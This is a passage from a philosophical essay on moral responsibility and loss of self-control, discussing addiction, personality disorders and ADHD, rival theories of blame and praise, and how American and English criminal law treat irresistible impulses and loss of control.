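Burdman concludes that addiction usually impairs control without removing it. In his example, Diego invites his partner Juan to meet his parents over dinner, and Juan turns up heavily intoxicated and behaves badly. If Juan has a severe addiction, Burdman thinks he is still to blame, but less than someone without an addiction who did the same thing, because the addiction made it harder for Juan to act on his reasons for staying sober.

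Diego still has to decide how much less. He might ask how severe Juan's addiction is, but psychiatrists call a case severe if the patient meets at least six of eleven criteria, not all of which have much to do with control. Control also varies with the situation. It is harder to refuse a drug among friends who are using it, and people without work or stable housing are less likely to succeed in quitting. If Diego finds that Juan stayed sober for an important meeting last week, he learns that Juan has some control, which Burdman's theory already implies. He doesn't learn how much control Juan had that afternoon.

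Burdman thinks Diego often has no way to find out. This seems right, and it applies to Mara too. If we can't measure Juan's control after years of relapses and recoveries, we can hardly expect to measure Mara's from one second at dinner.

### Pickard on personality disorder

People with a personality disorder have lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that harm them or those around them. In borderline personality disorder, these often include a fear of abandonment, intense anger and impulsive acts. People with antisocial personality disorder persistently violate the rights of others. According to *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, 64% of male offenders and 50% of female offenders have a personality disorder. The paper classes both personality disorders and addictions as "disorders of agency", because clinicians diagnose them partly from what people do.

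In 2011 Pickard argued that people with personality disorders are responsible for this behaviour. Ayob (2016), in *Agency in the absence of reason-responsiveness*, sets out the argument in order to criticise it:

1. Behaviour is either a mere bodily movement, such as a reflex, or a voluntary action, over which the person has choice and control.
2. Lashing out, self-harm and theft are not mere bodily movements, and people with personality disorders routinely refrain from them when they have an incentive to.
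3. So these are voluntary actions, and the people who do them are responsible for them.

Pickard doesn't conclude that we should be angry with them. She had worked in a therapeutic community, where patients and staff cooked, cleaned and had group therapy together. The staff held patients to account for harming themselves or others, but did so with compassion and usually managed not to blame them. At first Pickard could not see how this was possible. If the patients could help what they did, they seemed to be to blame, and if they couldn't, holding them to account seemed pointless.

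Pickard's solution was to separate responsibility from what she calls affective blame, meaning hostile feelings such as resentment and contempt. In the clinic, people call a patient responsible to identify what she has the power to change and encourage her to change it. Nobody else can stop cutting or drinking for her, and people try to change only what they believe is in their power. According to *No Blame No Gain?*, Pickard also thinks a responsible person may not deserve blame if she has an excuse.

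This is an attractive policy for a clinic, but it doesn't settle whether the patients had control. A patient may do better if she believes she could have kept her temper, even if she couldn't have. Pickard's case therefore depends on the evidence about incentives.

### Ayob's dogs and the burning house

Gloria Ayob thinks this evidence shows much less than Pickard supposes. She discusses only people with borderline or antisocial personality disorder who are persistently impulsive. People in general can suppress their impulses, but she points out that this doesn't show any particular person can. Most joggers can't run a mile in four minutes, even though some human beings can.

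Ayob then distinguishes two kinds of voluntary action. An action is minimally voluntary if the creature can control its behaviour, even without evaluating reasons. Dogs can do this, since they can learn to wait for a better treat. An action is substantively voluntary if the person can control it in the light of reasons that they systematically judge to be better or worse. She thinks blame requires substantive voluntariness.

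A free act still need not follow deliberation. A woman who hugs a friend on impulse may act voluntarily in the substantive sense, because she is sensitive to the norms about touching people and would not have hugged him if the hug had been unwelcome. Ayob contrasts her with someone oblivious to those norms, who is as likely to hit a person as to hug him. If Tom is generally sensitive to other people's needs, his leap resembles the woman's hug and he can take credit for it.

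Suppose a man with a personality disorder usually steals from a games shop, but not when a policewoman is nearby. Pickard would say that he chose not to steal. Ayob suggests that his fear of arrest may have been stronger than his impulse. She compares him to an agoraphobic who, like Mele's Fred, will leave his house if it catches fire. Following a point of Watson's, she holds that the agoraphobic made no choice, because one fear merely outweighed another.

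The drug experiments partly support her. *Development of a translational model to screen medications* found that rhesus monkeys traded cocaine against another reward in much the same way as humans, and nobody holds monkeys morally responsible. So a person could respond to incentives in this way without evaluating any reasons. But if we apply the comparison with the fire to every incentive, it wrongly implies that ordinary shoppers who would be afraid to steal in front of a policewoman are unable to choose. Ayob needs another way to distinguish the man in the games shop from these shoppers.

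### What a record of bad choices shows

Ayob answers by looking at the person's record and asking, like Smith, what they would do on similar occasions. An ordinary woman who drives home slightly over the alcohol limit would have walked on most similar nights, so she was merely reckless or weak-willed. A persistently impulsive person has no such record. Ayob says such a person would need a different personality to act well, not just slightly different circumstances. She infers that they either can't see the relevant reasons or can't be moved by them, and that blaming them is like blaming a colour-blind person for failing to appreciate a painting.

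The worry is that this would excuse anyone who behaves badly for long enough. A builder who has cheated his customers for thirty years would also need a different personality to deal honestly, but it would be absurd if cheating more people made him less responsible.

It wouldn't help Ayob much to say that the builder is not impulsive and has no disorder. Hartford and Stein (2024), in *Ignorance, Impairment and Quality of Will*, discuss Kleinbart, a man who tells an embarrassing story about his wife at dinner and doesn't notice her distress. In one version he has narcissistic personality disorder, and in another he just doesn't care about her. They argue that a diagnosis can't by itself explain why the first man should be less to blame, since personality shades gradually into disorder. Difficulty can't explain it either, because it may be just as hard for the uncaring man to make himself care.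 Either man might have had a cruel father, and neither chose his nature.

Hartford and Stein think we should ask how much concern each man's behaviour shows for his wife. They feel ambivalent about the narcissistic husband, but think the uncaring husband's wife may rightly resent him. If he told her how hard he found it to care about her, she might well resent him more.

A long record of harmful behaviour can come from not caring as well as from being unable to control oneself. Ayob's two case histories illustrate the difference. Ms A., who has borderline personality disorder, hit her husband's head against the steering column because he got lost on the way to the cinema. She had lost many jobs through her temper, and she usually felt guilty afterwards. Bill, who has antisocial personality disorder, moved from breaking windows to stealing cars for profit. At 18 he impulsively decided to rob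 a bank, walked into an electric company's office by mistake, and robbed that instead. His brother said that Bill no longer even pretended to be ashamed.

Bill's record suggests that he plans poorly, but also that he doesn't mind what he does to other people. He might be unable to mind, as some philosophers think psychopaths are, but we can't tell that from a list of his crimes. There is better evidence that Ms A. is unable to control her temper. Her guilt suggests that she sees reasons to keep it, and she loses it even with employers and strangers, when the consequences for her are serious. Apparently she couldn't control herself the way Locke's man could in front of a prince.

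So a record of bad choices is evidence that a person lacks an ability only if it includes failures she had strong reasons of her own to avoid, and preferably was trying to avoid. The builder's record includes no such failures, because cheating has served him well. Even Ms A.'s record is evidence only about her anger, not about her conduct in general. She may be fully able to hug her daughter because the child is sad, and it would be a mistake to deny her credit for that just because she sometimes hits people.

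### Baehni on borderline anger

In *Borderline personality disorder and moral responsibility*, Baehni (2025) looks more closely at anger like Ms A.'s. Recent studies suggest that people with the disorder are unusually sensitive to other people's feelings, so she rejects the idea that they lack empathy. This sensitivity may even worsen their anger, because they notice faint signs of hostility that others would miss and sometimes see hostility where there is none.

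Agnès Baehni argues that impulse explains only part of the aggression of people with the disorder, and that distorted beliefs explain much of the rest. Many of them see others as either wonderful or monstrous. Some also suspect, without good evidence, that others mean them harm. Their anger falls mostly on the people they depend on. Baehni cites a three-week study of 117 young women with a recent history of aggression, in which two thirds reported at least one aggressive urge, threat or act. Nearly half of the aggression targeted partners or former partners, and most of the rest targeted relatives, friends and roommates.

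Her main example is an invented man called Mario, whose parents abandoned him when he was two. His adoptive family love him, but he believes they are plotting to take his money, and he has slapped his mother several times. When they reassure him, he becomes more suspicious. Mario is therefore poor at acting on reasons when he is angry. He is also poor at recognising what reasons he has, because his beliefs about his family don't respond to evidence. Baehni adds that neither problem has to affect most of what he does in everyday life.

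In Baehni's example, Mario can't just decide to trust his mother, but he might come to trust her through therapy. Baehni thinks he would be indirectly to blame for his outbursts if he had been offered good treatment and given it up because it took too much time. But he has received no proper help, so she considers him less responsible than someone without the disorder. She cites long-term research in which more than two thirds of patients eventually recovered, which suggests that treatment is worth offering.

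She also compares Mario to a woman who puts cyanide in her mother's tea, believing that it is sugar. Neither knows an important fact about what they are doing. But this comparison excuses Mario too easily. The woman would have done nothing wrong if her belief had been true, whereas Mario still shouldn't have slapped his mother even if she had been after his money. His false belief makes his anger easier to understand, but it doesn't justify the slap any more than a real insult justified Mara's throw. To excuse the slap, Baehni has to rely on Mario's difficulty controlling himself once he is angry.

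Baehni admits that some aggressive patients have no such false beliefs and simply don't see that they have done wrong. She thinks they are often excused too, because admitting fault would threaten their fragile sense of who they are. In her view, a greedy businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable is not excused, because his ignorance comes from vices such as arrogance. This distinction is harder to defend, since an arrogant man may also find it almost unbearable to admit that he is wrong. Hartford and Stein's question about the two husbands also applies here.

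### Koi on ADHD and access

People with ADHD have lasting difficulty with attention, restlessness or impulsiveness, usually from childhood. Those who think ADHD reduces responsibility often point to its genetic and neurodevelopmental causes. Koi argues in *Born which Way?* that these causes matter less than people suppose, because a genetic cause doesn't show what someone is unable to do, and everyone's self-control has causes of some kind.

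Koi thinks that ADHD restricts only some forms of self-control, and that people with ADHD can still use situational self-control, which means arranging their surroundings so that they have less to resist. A student who can't ignore her phone by effort alone might give it to a flatmate and work in a quiet library. But not everyone has access to such methods. Another student with the same symptoms may share a noisy room with two brothers and need his phone in case his employer calls him in to work.

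If both students miss a deadline, an excuse based on their brains would apply equally to both. Koi would instead ask whether each student had access to a way of controlling themselves. The second student then has an excuse that the first lacks, based on his situation rather than on what kind of agent he is. This is close to Brink and Nelkin's view that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.

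People have to think of these arrangements in advance and keep them up, which takes some of the planning and attention that ADHD can impair. Someone who forgets things may also forget to set a reminder. A library may be open to the student, in that nobody would stop her from going in, but still be out of her reach if she never gets round to leaving the house. So Koi's test needs facts about the person as well as the facts it rightly adds about her circumstances.

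The test also works for the other two conditions. Housing and work affect whether people manage to give up drugs, and Baehni's verdict on Mario depends on whether anyone has offered him treatment. In each case, someone else with the same brain and impulses might have had more control with more help.

### Lasting and momentary loss of control

All three conditions can last for years, but the loss of control is usually intermittent. The woman who has given up drinking corrects nearly all her distorted thoughts, Mario copes with much of daily life, and the student works well in the library. People with these conditions have a lasting tendency to lose control in certain situations, or more often than other people do. We therefore can't infer from a diagnosis whether someone could have stopped on a particular occasion.

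Some people with addictions may be exceptions. *Testing and Refining Marc Lewis's Critique of the Brain Disease Model* describes Anke Snoek's proposal that they go through a "duress stage", in which neither their values nor the methods of self-control available to them have much effect on their drug use. Snoek thinks they still have a choice at this stage. But the methods that help other people prepare for temptation would do little for them, so their loss of control is lasting in a stronger sense than the woman's or the student's.

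For most people, a lasting weakness differs from a single lapse mainly because it gives them warning. Suppose Mara had never lost her temper before. She would have had no reason to prepare for the dinner, and everything would depend on what she could do in the second after the insult. Now suppose she has thrown something at each of the last ten family dinners, although she was ashamed every time and had tried hard to stop. Her record makes it more likely that she couldn't have held her arm still once angry, but it also means she knew what might happen. She could have sat at the far end of the table, asked her sister to step in when the teasing began, or drunk from a plastic cup.

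Her record may therefore make her less to blame for the throw but more to blame for arriving unprepared. Blaming her for the throw because she had not prepared would be tracing, and it would be fair only if she had been able to prepare. She would be much less to blame if her family had insisted that she come, seated her beside her cousin and laughed when she asked for help.

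## What each answer implies for praise, blame and punishment

Even if Mara's family knew exactly how much control she had at dinner, they could disagree about whether to blame her, because they might disagree about what free will requires. Suppose that Mara could have kept her arm still, though it would have been hard. Suppose also that she was calm while she wrote the letter and could have stopped at any point in the week, and that Tom leapt because he saw that a child was in danger.

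The table shows what four views imply for praise, blame and punishment. One of them, attributionism, holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters, even if they couldn't control it.

| View | Mara's glass | Tom's rescue | Mara's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise requirement | Not to blame | No credit | To blame |
| Capacity requirement | To blame, perhaps less | Credit | To blame |
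| Attributionism | To blame | Credit | To blame, probably more |
| Free-will scepticism | No deserved blame | No deserved praise | No deserved blame |

### If free acts must come from deliberation

Under the exercise requirement, only the letter was a free act, so Mara's cousin has no grounds to blame her for the glass, and Tom deserves no credit for saving the child.

The requirement also excludes most of what people do each day. A man might make his daughter's breakfast, snap at his wife, let another driver out of a side road and forget to ring his mother, all without deliberating. If he also spent five minutes choosing a tie, that may have been his only free act of the morning. His wife would have nothing to forgive, and his daughter would have nothing to thank him for.

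If people are to blame only for acts that come from their deliberation, thoughtless people escape blame. Suppose three guests each throw a glass at a man who has insulted them. Ann stops to think, decides that he deserves it, and throws. Beth stops to think, sees that it would be wrong, and throws anyway. Carol throws without thinking, and has never tried to restrain herself before hitting anyone. Under this rule, only Ann is to blame, because only her throw came from her deliberation. Beth is excused even though she knew better than Ann did, and Carol is excused even though she has never tried to control her impulses.

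A defender of the requirement can accept these results. She can say that we may admire Tom as we admire a singer's voice, without thinking he deserves credit, and that Mara's family may keep glasses away from her as they would from a toddler. This position is consistent, but it would mean giving up most of our gratitude and resentment, and we would need a very strong argument to do that.

### If the capacity is enough

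On the capacity requirement, Mara is to blame for both the glass and the letter, since she could have recognised the reasons against each and acted on them. Tom can take credit because he responded to the child's danger, though he had no time to think. But people don't earn praise just by using this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we may reasonably blame people for minor wrongs, but that minimally decent behaviour doesn't seem to be enough for praise. Mara wouldn't earn praise for passing the salt, but Tom can earn it because he risked his life.

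There are three possible reasons to blame Mara less for the glass than for the letter. It may have been harder for her to stop, she had less opportunity to stop, and the throw may reveal less about her character.

If difficulty reduces blame when someone fails, it should increase praise when she succeeds, and it seems to. If Mara had gripped the glass and put it down again, her sister might have congratulated her, but nobody congratulates a calm guest for not throwing a glass.

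Opportunity, by contrast, depends on how many chances a person has and how good they are. Suppose Mara has a 20% chance of stopping each time she can reconsider, both when she is about to throw a glass at dinner and when she is writing an angry letter over the following week. At dinner she gets one chance, so she has an 80% chance of throwing the glass. During the week she gets ten chances. If they are independent, she has only about an 11% chance of passing up all ten and sending the letter. Stopping is equally hard each time, but she could much more easily have avoided sending the letter than throwing the glass. The ten chances wouldn't really be independent, because the same grudge would affect them all. But she still had ten, and they were better than the one at dinner, since she could have shown the letter to her sister or left it in a drawer.

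Our blame for Mara depends on both how hard it was to stop herself and how much opportunity she had to do so, and both concern how much control she had. If the insult had only mildly annoyed her and she had thrown the glass just as fast, we would blame her more, even though she would have had no more time, because stopping would have been easy. If she had raged for an hour before throwing it, we would also blame her more, because she could have left the room.

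Hume explained our leniency about hasty acts in terms of character instead. If he was right, we should blame someone less for a violent outburst when it is out of character. But when Blakey and Kremsmayer (2018), in *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control*, asked 759 people about a man who attacked his neighbour with a hammer in a rage, people blamed him more if he was normally controlled than if he was normally impulsive. They seem to have taken his usual restraint as a sign that he could have restrained himself this time.

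Mara's character matters when her sister is deciding whether to invite her again, but control matters more to how much resentment Mara deserves.

The capacity requirement also explains why haste counts in Mara's favour but not against Tom. Responding well to reasons is harder within a second than within a week, so Mara has a partial excuse for responding badly. Tom responded well despite that difficulty. Even if the rescue was easy for him because he cares so much about children, that care is part of what we admire, and the rescue was still harder than it would have been with time to plan.

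### Answerability without control

The American moral philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith think we can hold Mara responsible without knowing whether she could have stopped. In their view, a person is answerable for whatever reflects her evaluative judgments, meaning her views about what counts as a reason and how much it counts. In a 2005 paper, Smith described forgetting a close friend's birthday. She hadn't chosen to forget, but someone who cares about a friend as much as she should will usually remember the friend's birthday. So the friend could fairly ask her to explain herself, and she owed the friend an apology.

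On this view, throwing the glass reflects Mara's judgment that her wounded pride mattered more than her cousin's face. The letter reflects her judgment that he deserved to suffer. She held that judgment for a week, so the letter probably shows a worse attitude. Tom's leap reflects how much the child's life mattered to him. Attributionists would not hold Mara answerable if a seizure had jerked her arm, because the movement wouldn't reflect her judgment about what matters.

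P. F. Strawson's work gives this view some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that resentment and gratitude are largely responses to the quality of other people's will towards us. We resent someone who hurts us out of malice far more than someone who causes the same injury by accident. But this doesn't show that control is irrelevant, because people who injure us by accident usually haven't chosen to hurt us either.

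It is less clear what attributionists should say if Mara was horrified even as she let go of the glass. If she judged at that moment that she mustn't throw it, the throw seems to conflict with her judgment. Smith replies that the relevant judgments need not be conscious beliefs. They can be tendencies to see certain things as important, and Mara may have tended to see revenge that way. This is plausible in many cases, but if every emotion that conflicts with someone's beliefs reveals another judgment, Smith's view is as hard to refute as the Stoics' theory that every passion involves assent.

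Neil Levy objected in 2005 that attributionists confuse being bad with being blameworthy. We can call Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son, cruel, but Levy thinks it would be unfair to blame him for his values, because he had no control over acquiring them and can't see that they are wrong. Likewise, if Mara could not have stopped herself, the throw may show something ugly about her without being her fault.

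Scanlon can reply that blame, as he understands it, isn't a penalty. In his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, he argued that to blame someone is to conclude that her attitudes have damaged one's relationship with her, and to change one's own attitudes accordingly. The cousin might stop confiding in Mara, or stop wishing her well as he used to. He doesn't owe her unconditional trust, so he can fairly withdraw it even if she couldn't help being hostile.

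This is a good defence of losing trust in someone, but a less convincing defence of the other things people do when they blame. The cousin may also shout at Mara, demand an apology and want her to feel terrible. Mara could reasonably object to that treatment if she had been unable to avoid doing what she did.

### Attributability and accountability

Gary Watson's 1996 distinction between attributability and accountability helps to locate the disagreement. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she values, so that we can call her brave, cowardly or cruel because of it. She is *accountable* for the act if other people may hold her to a demand and treat her badly for failing to meet it. Watson imagined a person who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a risky one she would find more rewarding. We may think her cowardly, but it isn't our business to make her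 answer for it. Watson thought it fair to hold people accountable only if they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being treated badly.

If we accept this distinction, Smith and Levy may both be partly right. Even if Mara could not stop herself, her throw could be attributable to her, and her cousin could reasonably think worse of her. She would be accountable only if she could have stopped. But neither philosopher accepts this compromise. Smith argued in 2012 that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, and that when we call someone cruel we are already asking her to justify herself. Levy doubts that attributability alone is a kind of responsibility at all.

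In 2011 David Shoemaker argued that there are three kinds of responsibility, which he called attributability, answerability and accountability. He thought Scanlon had failed to separate attributability from answerability, which depends on what the person judged to be a good reason. Frankfurt's example of a mother who can't bring herself to give up her child shows the difference. Keeping the child expresses her love, so we can attribute it to her. But if someone asks why she thought it was the better choice, she has no answer, because she thought it was the worse one. For Shoemaker, accountability involves how a person regards others and whether that person can understand their demands.

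If a psychopath had written the letter to Mara's cousin, it would be attributable to the psychopath, and she could answer for her reasons for writing it. But if she couldn't grasp why the cousin's pain should matter to her, she might not be accountable for it.

Watson's distinction is useful because it allows two questions about Mara to have different answers. Her cousin can learn what she thinks of him without knowing whether she could have kept her arm still, but he needs to know that before he can say she deserves to suffer for throwing the glass. Attributionism therefore doesn't remove the need for control in punishment, unless punishing someone is only a way of telling her that we think badly of her.

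### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Now suppose Mara couldn't have stopped herself at dinner. She might still be responsible because of something she did earlier. Imagine she knew that wine made her temper worse, had once thrown a plate after three glasses, and drank three glasses anyway. Her responsibility for throwing the glass would then depend on three facts: she had control when she drank, she could have foreseen that she might hurt someone, and the drinking helped cause the throw.

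Tracing only partly helps defenders of the exercise requirement, because it has to end in an act that resulted from deliberation. If Mara thought about the risk and decided that the wine was worth it, they can blame her. If she just kept accepting refills while she talked, they have to look further back, perhaps to her decision to come to dinner, which she may also have made without deliberating. The capacity requirement allows blame in either case, as long as she was able to refuse the wine.

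Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that people often can't foresee what their earlier choices will lead to. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude and inconsiderate when he lays off employees. Jeff acts this way because he is a jerk, which he set out to become at fifteen after noticing that jerks were popular with girls. His rudeness seems to trace back to that decision, but no fifteen-year-old could reasonably foresee that it would lead him to lay people off badly. Vargas concluded that either we are responsible for much less than we think, or tracing actions to earlier choices does less to explain responsibility than philosophers had assumed.

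John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that it was enough for Jeff to be able to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, even if he couldn't foresee the meeting in such detail. This seems right about Mara's drinking, since she could foresee that she might hurt someone without knowing who would insult her. It is less convincing about habits formed in early childhood. A six-year-old who learns that tantrums work can't be expected to foresee, even in general terms, what sort of adult she will become.

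Another reply is that Jeff can be responsible without tracing. If he can still see that his employees deserve courtesy, and can show it, he is responsible for his rudeness now. On the capacity requirement, this is probably the right account of many people with bad characters.

Matt King argued in 2014 that we don't need tracing even for drunk drivers, because we can blame them for recklessly risking an accident. Suppose Mara's equally hot-tempered sister also drinks three glasses of wine, but nobody insults her. Both women take the same risk. Under tracing, Mara is responsible for injuring her cousin and her sister isn't responsible for any injury, though the only difference between them is what their cousin happened to say. King's view lets us blame them equally for drinking. The cousin may feel that this ignores what happened to him, but Mara can owe him an apology and the cost of his stitches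 without being more blameworthy than her sister.

Vargas's objection also applies to praise. If Tom couldn't have stayed on the pavement, and we trace his credit to earlier choices that made him kind, he deserves credit only if he could have foreseen that those choices would lead him to help people. But he probably just liked looking after his little brother. It would be better to give him credit for what he did in the road.

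### What free-will sceptics would keep

Free-will sceptics think that Mara does not deserve blame for either act. Two of these sceptics, Derk Pereboom and the American philosopher Gregg Caruso, think her cousin could still say a great deal to her, though some people worry that scepticism leaves the cousin with nothing to say.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pereboom would keep some of our ordinary ways of blaming people, provided they protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. He calls the central one moral protest. Mara's cousin can tell her that what she did was wrong, ask her to admit it and insist that she never do it again, all without wanting her to suffer. Tom's neighbours can be delighted with him and thank him warmly, as long as they don't think he deserves a reward simply for what he did.

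J. J. C. Smart also justified blame by its results. According to the encyclopedia, Smart thought that holding Mara responsible means thinking she would have refrained if given a motive to, and that any sanctions should aim to give her one. Critics objected that this view could justify punishing an innocent person if doing so did enough good. Sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso therefore appeal to rights, especially the right to defend ourselves and others, to limit what may be done to people.

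Caruso bases his proposals for criminal justice on quarantine. We may isolate someone who has a dangerous infectious disease, even though she doesn't deserve it, because other people have a right to protection. We must not restrict her more than necessary, and must treat her well and try to cure her. Caruso would treat dangerous offenders the same way and put much more effort into preventing crime by reducing poverty, abuse and other causes.

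This policy could reverse the usual treatment of the glass and the letter. If Mara often loses her temper but will probably never write another cruel letter, the throw gives her family more reason to restrict her than the letter does. They might ask her not to drink at dinner, or stop inviting her for a while. Someone who thinks the letter deserves more blame would find it odd that she suffers more for the throw. Caruso could answer that the restrictions aren't a punishment. But Mara might be just as unhappy about missing Christmas, and if her temper can't be cured, the restrictions could last much longer than a punishment would. The rule that restrictions must be no greater than necessary is therefore very important to his theory, but it protects people only as well as others can predict who is dangerous.

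Saul Smilansky objected in 2011 that if offenders don't deserve to be locked up, we would have to compensate them by making prisons as pleasant as hotels, which would be very expensive and would not deter anyone. Neil Levy replied that sceptics owe prisoners some compensation but not full compensation, and that society could afford it. The comparison with quarantine supports him, since we owe quarantined people decent conditions but nobody thinks we owe them luxury.

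In practice, moral protest closely resembles Pickard's responsibility without blame, although Pickard, unlike Pereboom, thinks her patients are responsible for what they do. A sceptic and a compatibilist could therefore run a clinic in the same way. They would disagree about punishment that didn't protect, reform or deter anyone. Only someone who believes in deserved blame could have a reason to impose such punishment, and many compatibilists wouldn't want to impose it either.

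### Irresistible impulses in American courts

Criminal courts can't wait for philosophers to agree. They have to decide whether to excuse people who say that they couldn't control themselves.

Under the M'Naghten rule, which English judges formulated in 1843, a defendant is legally insane if mental disease prevented him from knowing what he was doing or knowing that it was wrong. From the mid-nineteenth century, a growing number of American states also excused defendants whose mental illness had made them unable to resist an impulse or control their actions. This irresistible-impulse test is a version of the capacity requirement, but it covers only people with a mental disease or defect, so it would not have helped Mara, who was just angry.

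The case of Robert Lyons, an addict charged with obtaining narcotics by fraud, shows why many courts and legislatures abandoned the test. Doctors had prescribed the drugs for several painful illnesses, and Lyons offered evidence that addiction had damaged his brain and left him unable to obey the law. The federal appeals court that heard his case had for years excused people whose mental disease left them without substantial capacity either to appreciate that their conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. In *United States v. Lyons* (1984), Judge Gee's majority opinion dropped the part about conforming to the law.

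Gee's main reason was that most psychiatrists now thought they had no accurate scientific way to measure a person's capacity for self-control. He quoted the American Psychiatric Association as saying that the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person merely failed to resist "is probably no sharper than between twilight and dusk." He also argued that defendants could easily fake a lack of control, that psychiatric testimony about it confused juries, and that most psychotic people who couldn't control themselves would also fail to understand what they were doing. Finally, prosecutors had to prove sanity beyond reasonable doubt, which was almost impossible if nobody could measure control. He concluded that until the science improved, the law should treat every criminal impulse as resistible.

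In his dissent, Judge Rubin (1984) argued that punishing someone for what he could not avoid is punishment without fault. He thought the limits of psychiatry did not matter, because juries regularly infer states of mind that nobody can observe, such as whether a defendant acted from necessity or under coercion. He also thought that critics greatly exaggerated how often the insanity defence was used. People in Wyoming estimated that between 13% and 57% of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. The true figure was about one in 200, and only one of the 102 defendants who entered the plea was acquitted.

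Rubin pointed out that courts could limit the test without abolishing it. Another appeals court had refused to let a compulsive gambler use his disorder as a defence to transporting stolen jewellery, since an urge to gamble doesn't show that someone can't stop himself from moving stolen goods. That is a sensible way to prevent abuse, and it follows from the capacity requirement, which concerns whether the person could have refrained from the particular act.

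Rubin seems right about fairness. Gee admitted that some people might lack control, and under his rule courts convict them along with everyone else. But a test nobody can apply reliably will excuse some people who could have stopped. The two judges disagreed mainly about which mistake is worse.

Politics also played a part. In 1982 a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity after he shot President Reagan, and many people were outraged. FindLaw's *At the end of its term the Supreme Court denies mentally ill defendants right to a fair trial* describes the narrower insanity laws that generally followed. In 1984 Congress removed the control test from federal law, as English (1988) explains in *Light Between Twilight and Dusk*, but some states have kept it.

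Other states consider control at sentencing. In Kansas, a mentally ill defendant who formed the intention to kill can't escape conviction by showing that he couldn't control himself, but he can use the same evidence to ask for a shorter sentence or for treatment in a hospital. The Supreme Court upheld Kansas's law in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020). Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan set out the state's reasoning that a sentencing judge can weigh degrees of blame, whereas a jury must assign all of it or none. This works well for a defendant who found it very hard to stop, but less well for one who couldn't stop, because under the capacity requirement he should not have been convicted at all.

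### Loss of control in English law

English law makes some allowance for ordinary anger, but only in murder cases. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which replaced the old defence of provocation, a killer is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if:

- she killed because she lost her self-control;
- she lost it because she feared serious violence, or because of something extremely grave that gave her a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged; and
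- a person of her age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in her circumstances.

If there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence matters because murder carries a mandatory life sentence, while a judge can choose the sentence for manslaughter.

Suppose Mara meant to injure her cousin seriously, and the glass cut an artery and killed him. In England, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. She may have lost her self-control, but an insult at dinner is hardly an extremely grave wrong. She can't rely on her hot temper either, because the jury must ignore circumstances that are relevant only because they affect her general capacity for self-restraint. She would probably be convicted of murder.

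The capacity requirement can't fully explain this law. If Mara was unable to stop herself, she should be acquitted, not convicted of manslaughter, so losing self-control in law must usually mean something less than being unable to stop. The gravity of what her cousin said also doesn't determine how much control she had, since a trivial insult might enrage her as much as a terrible one. Yet the law makes allowances for her only if she had good reason to be angry and a normal person might also have lost control. The verdict therefore depends on whether her anger was justified as well as on whether she could control it.

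The law also distinguishes between angry killings and planned ones. A killer can't use the defence if she acted in "a considered desire for revenge", so Mara could not have used it if she had spent the week preparing to poison her cousin, however angry she was. A killer also can't rely on a provocation she encouraged in order to have an excuse for violence. This second rule is similar to tracing, because it holds her responsible for something she did before she lost control.

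The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, had recommended in 2006 that the defence should not require a loss of self-control. Its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) explains that the requirement caused confusion when some time passed between the provocation and the killing. The requirement also favoured men's typical reactions over women's, which more often combine anger with fear, frustration and desperation. A woman whose husband has beaten her for years may not lose control at the moment he hits her. The government kept the requirement because it feared that people who killed in cold blood could otherwise use the defence.

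Parliament made one concession by dropping the requirement that the loss of control be sudden, but delay can still defeat the defence. In one case, a man killed someone who had provoked him over several weeks, and the Court of Appeal agreed that a twelve-hour cooling-off period meant the jury need not consider the defence. The law still doesn't define loss of control. This leaves abused women in a difficult position, because a woman who waits until her husband is asleep may look calm although she is terrified.

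England also retains a partial control test for people with mental disorders, called diminished responsibility. It too reduces murder to manslaughter, if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand her conduct, form a rational judgment or exercise self-control, and helps to explain the killing. English juries can therefore recognise that a killer had some control but less than most people, whereas some American courts convict or acquit on an all-or-nothing test of control.

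The Law Commission is reviewing the law of homicide again. According to its *Law of homicide*, the consultation on homicide offences ended on 30 September 2026, and the Commission is analysing the responses. It expects to consult on defences and on sentencing for murder in the summer of 2027 and publish its final report in 2028. Until the government and Parliament act on its recommendations, the 2009 rules remain in force.

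The Law Commission has provisionally proposed dividing murder into two degrees. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence. Killing with intent only to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life. If someone intended to kill but successfully pleaded loss of control or diminished responsibility, the verdict would be "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter. The Commission argues that calling the crime manslaughter fails to show that the killer intended to kill.

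For second-degree murder, the Law Commission proposes that loss of control should affect only the sentence. If Mara had lost control and tried to kill her cousin, and had met the conditions for the defence, the verdict would reflect her partial excuse. If she had lost control in the same way but intended only to injure him seriously, she would be guilty of second-degree murder and the verdict would not reflect her excuse, though a judge could still give her a shorter sentence. If a verdict is supposed to show how blameworthy someone was, it seems wrong to leave out the excuse of the person with the less serious intention.

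### Youth and the death penalty

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before they were eighteen. Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he and a younger friend broke into a woman's house, tied her up and threw her from a bridge into a river, where she drowned. Simmons had planned the murder and told friends that they could get away with it because they were minors.

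Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave three reasons for considering young offenders less blameworthy than adults. They are less mature and more likely to act recklessly, they are more vulnerable to pressure from others and less able to leave a bad environment, and their characters are still forming. These correspond quite closely to difficulty, opportunity and character, the reasons for blaming Mara less for the glass.

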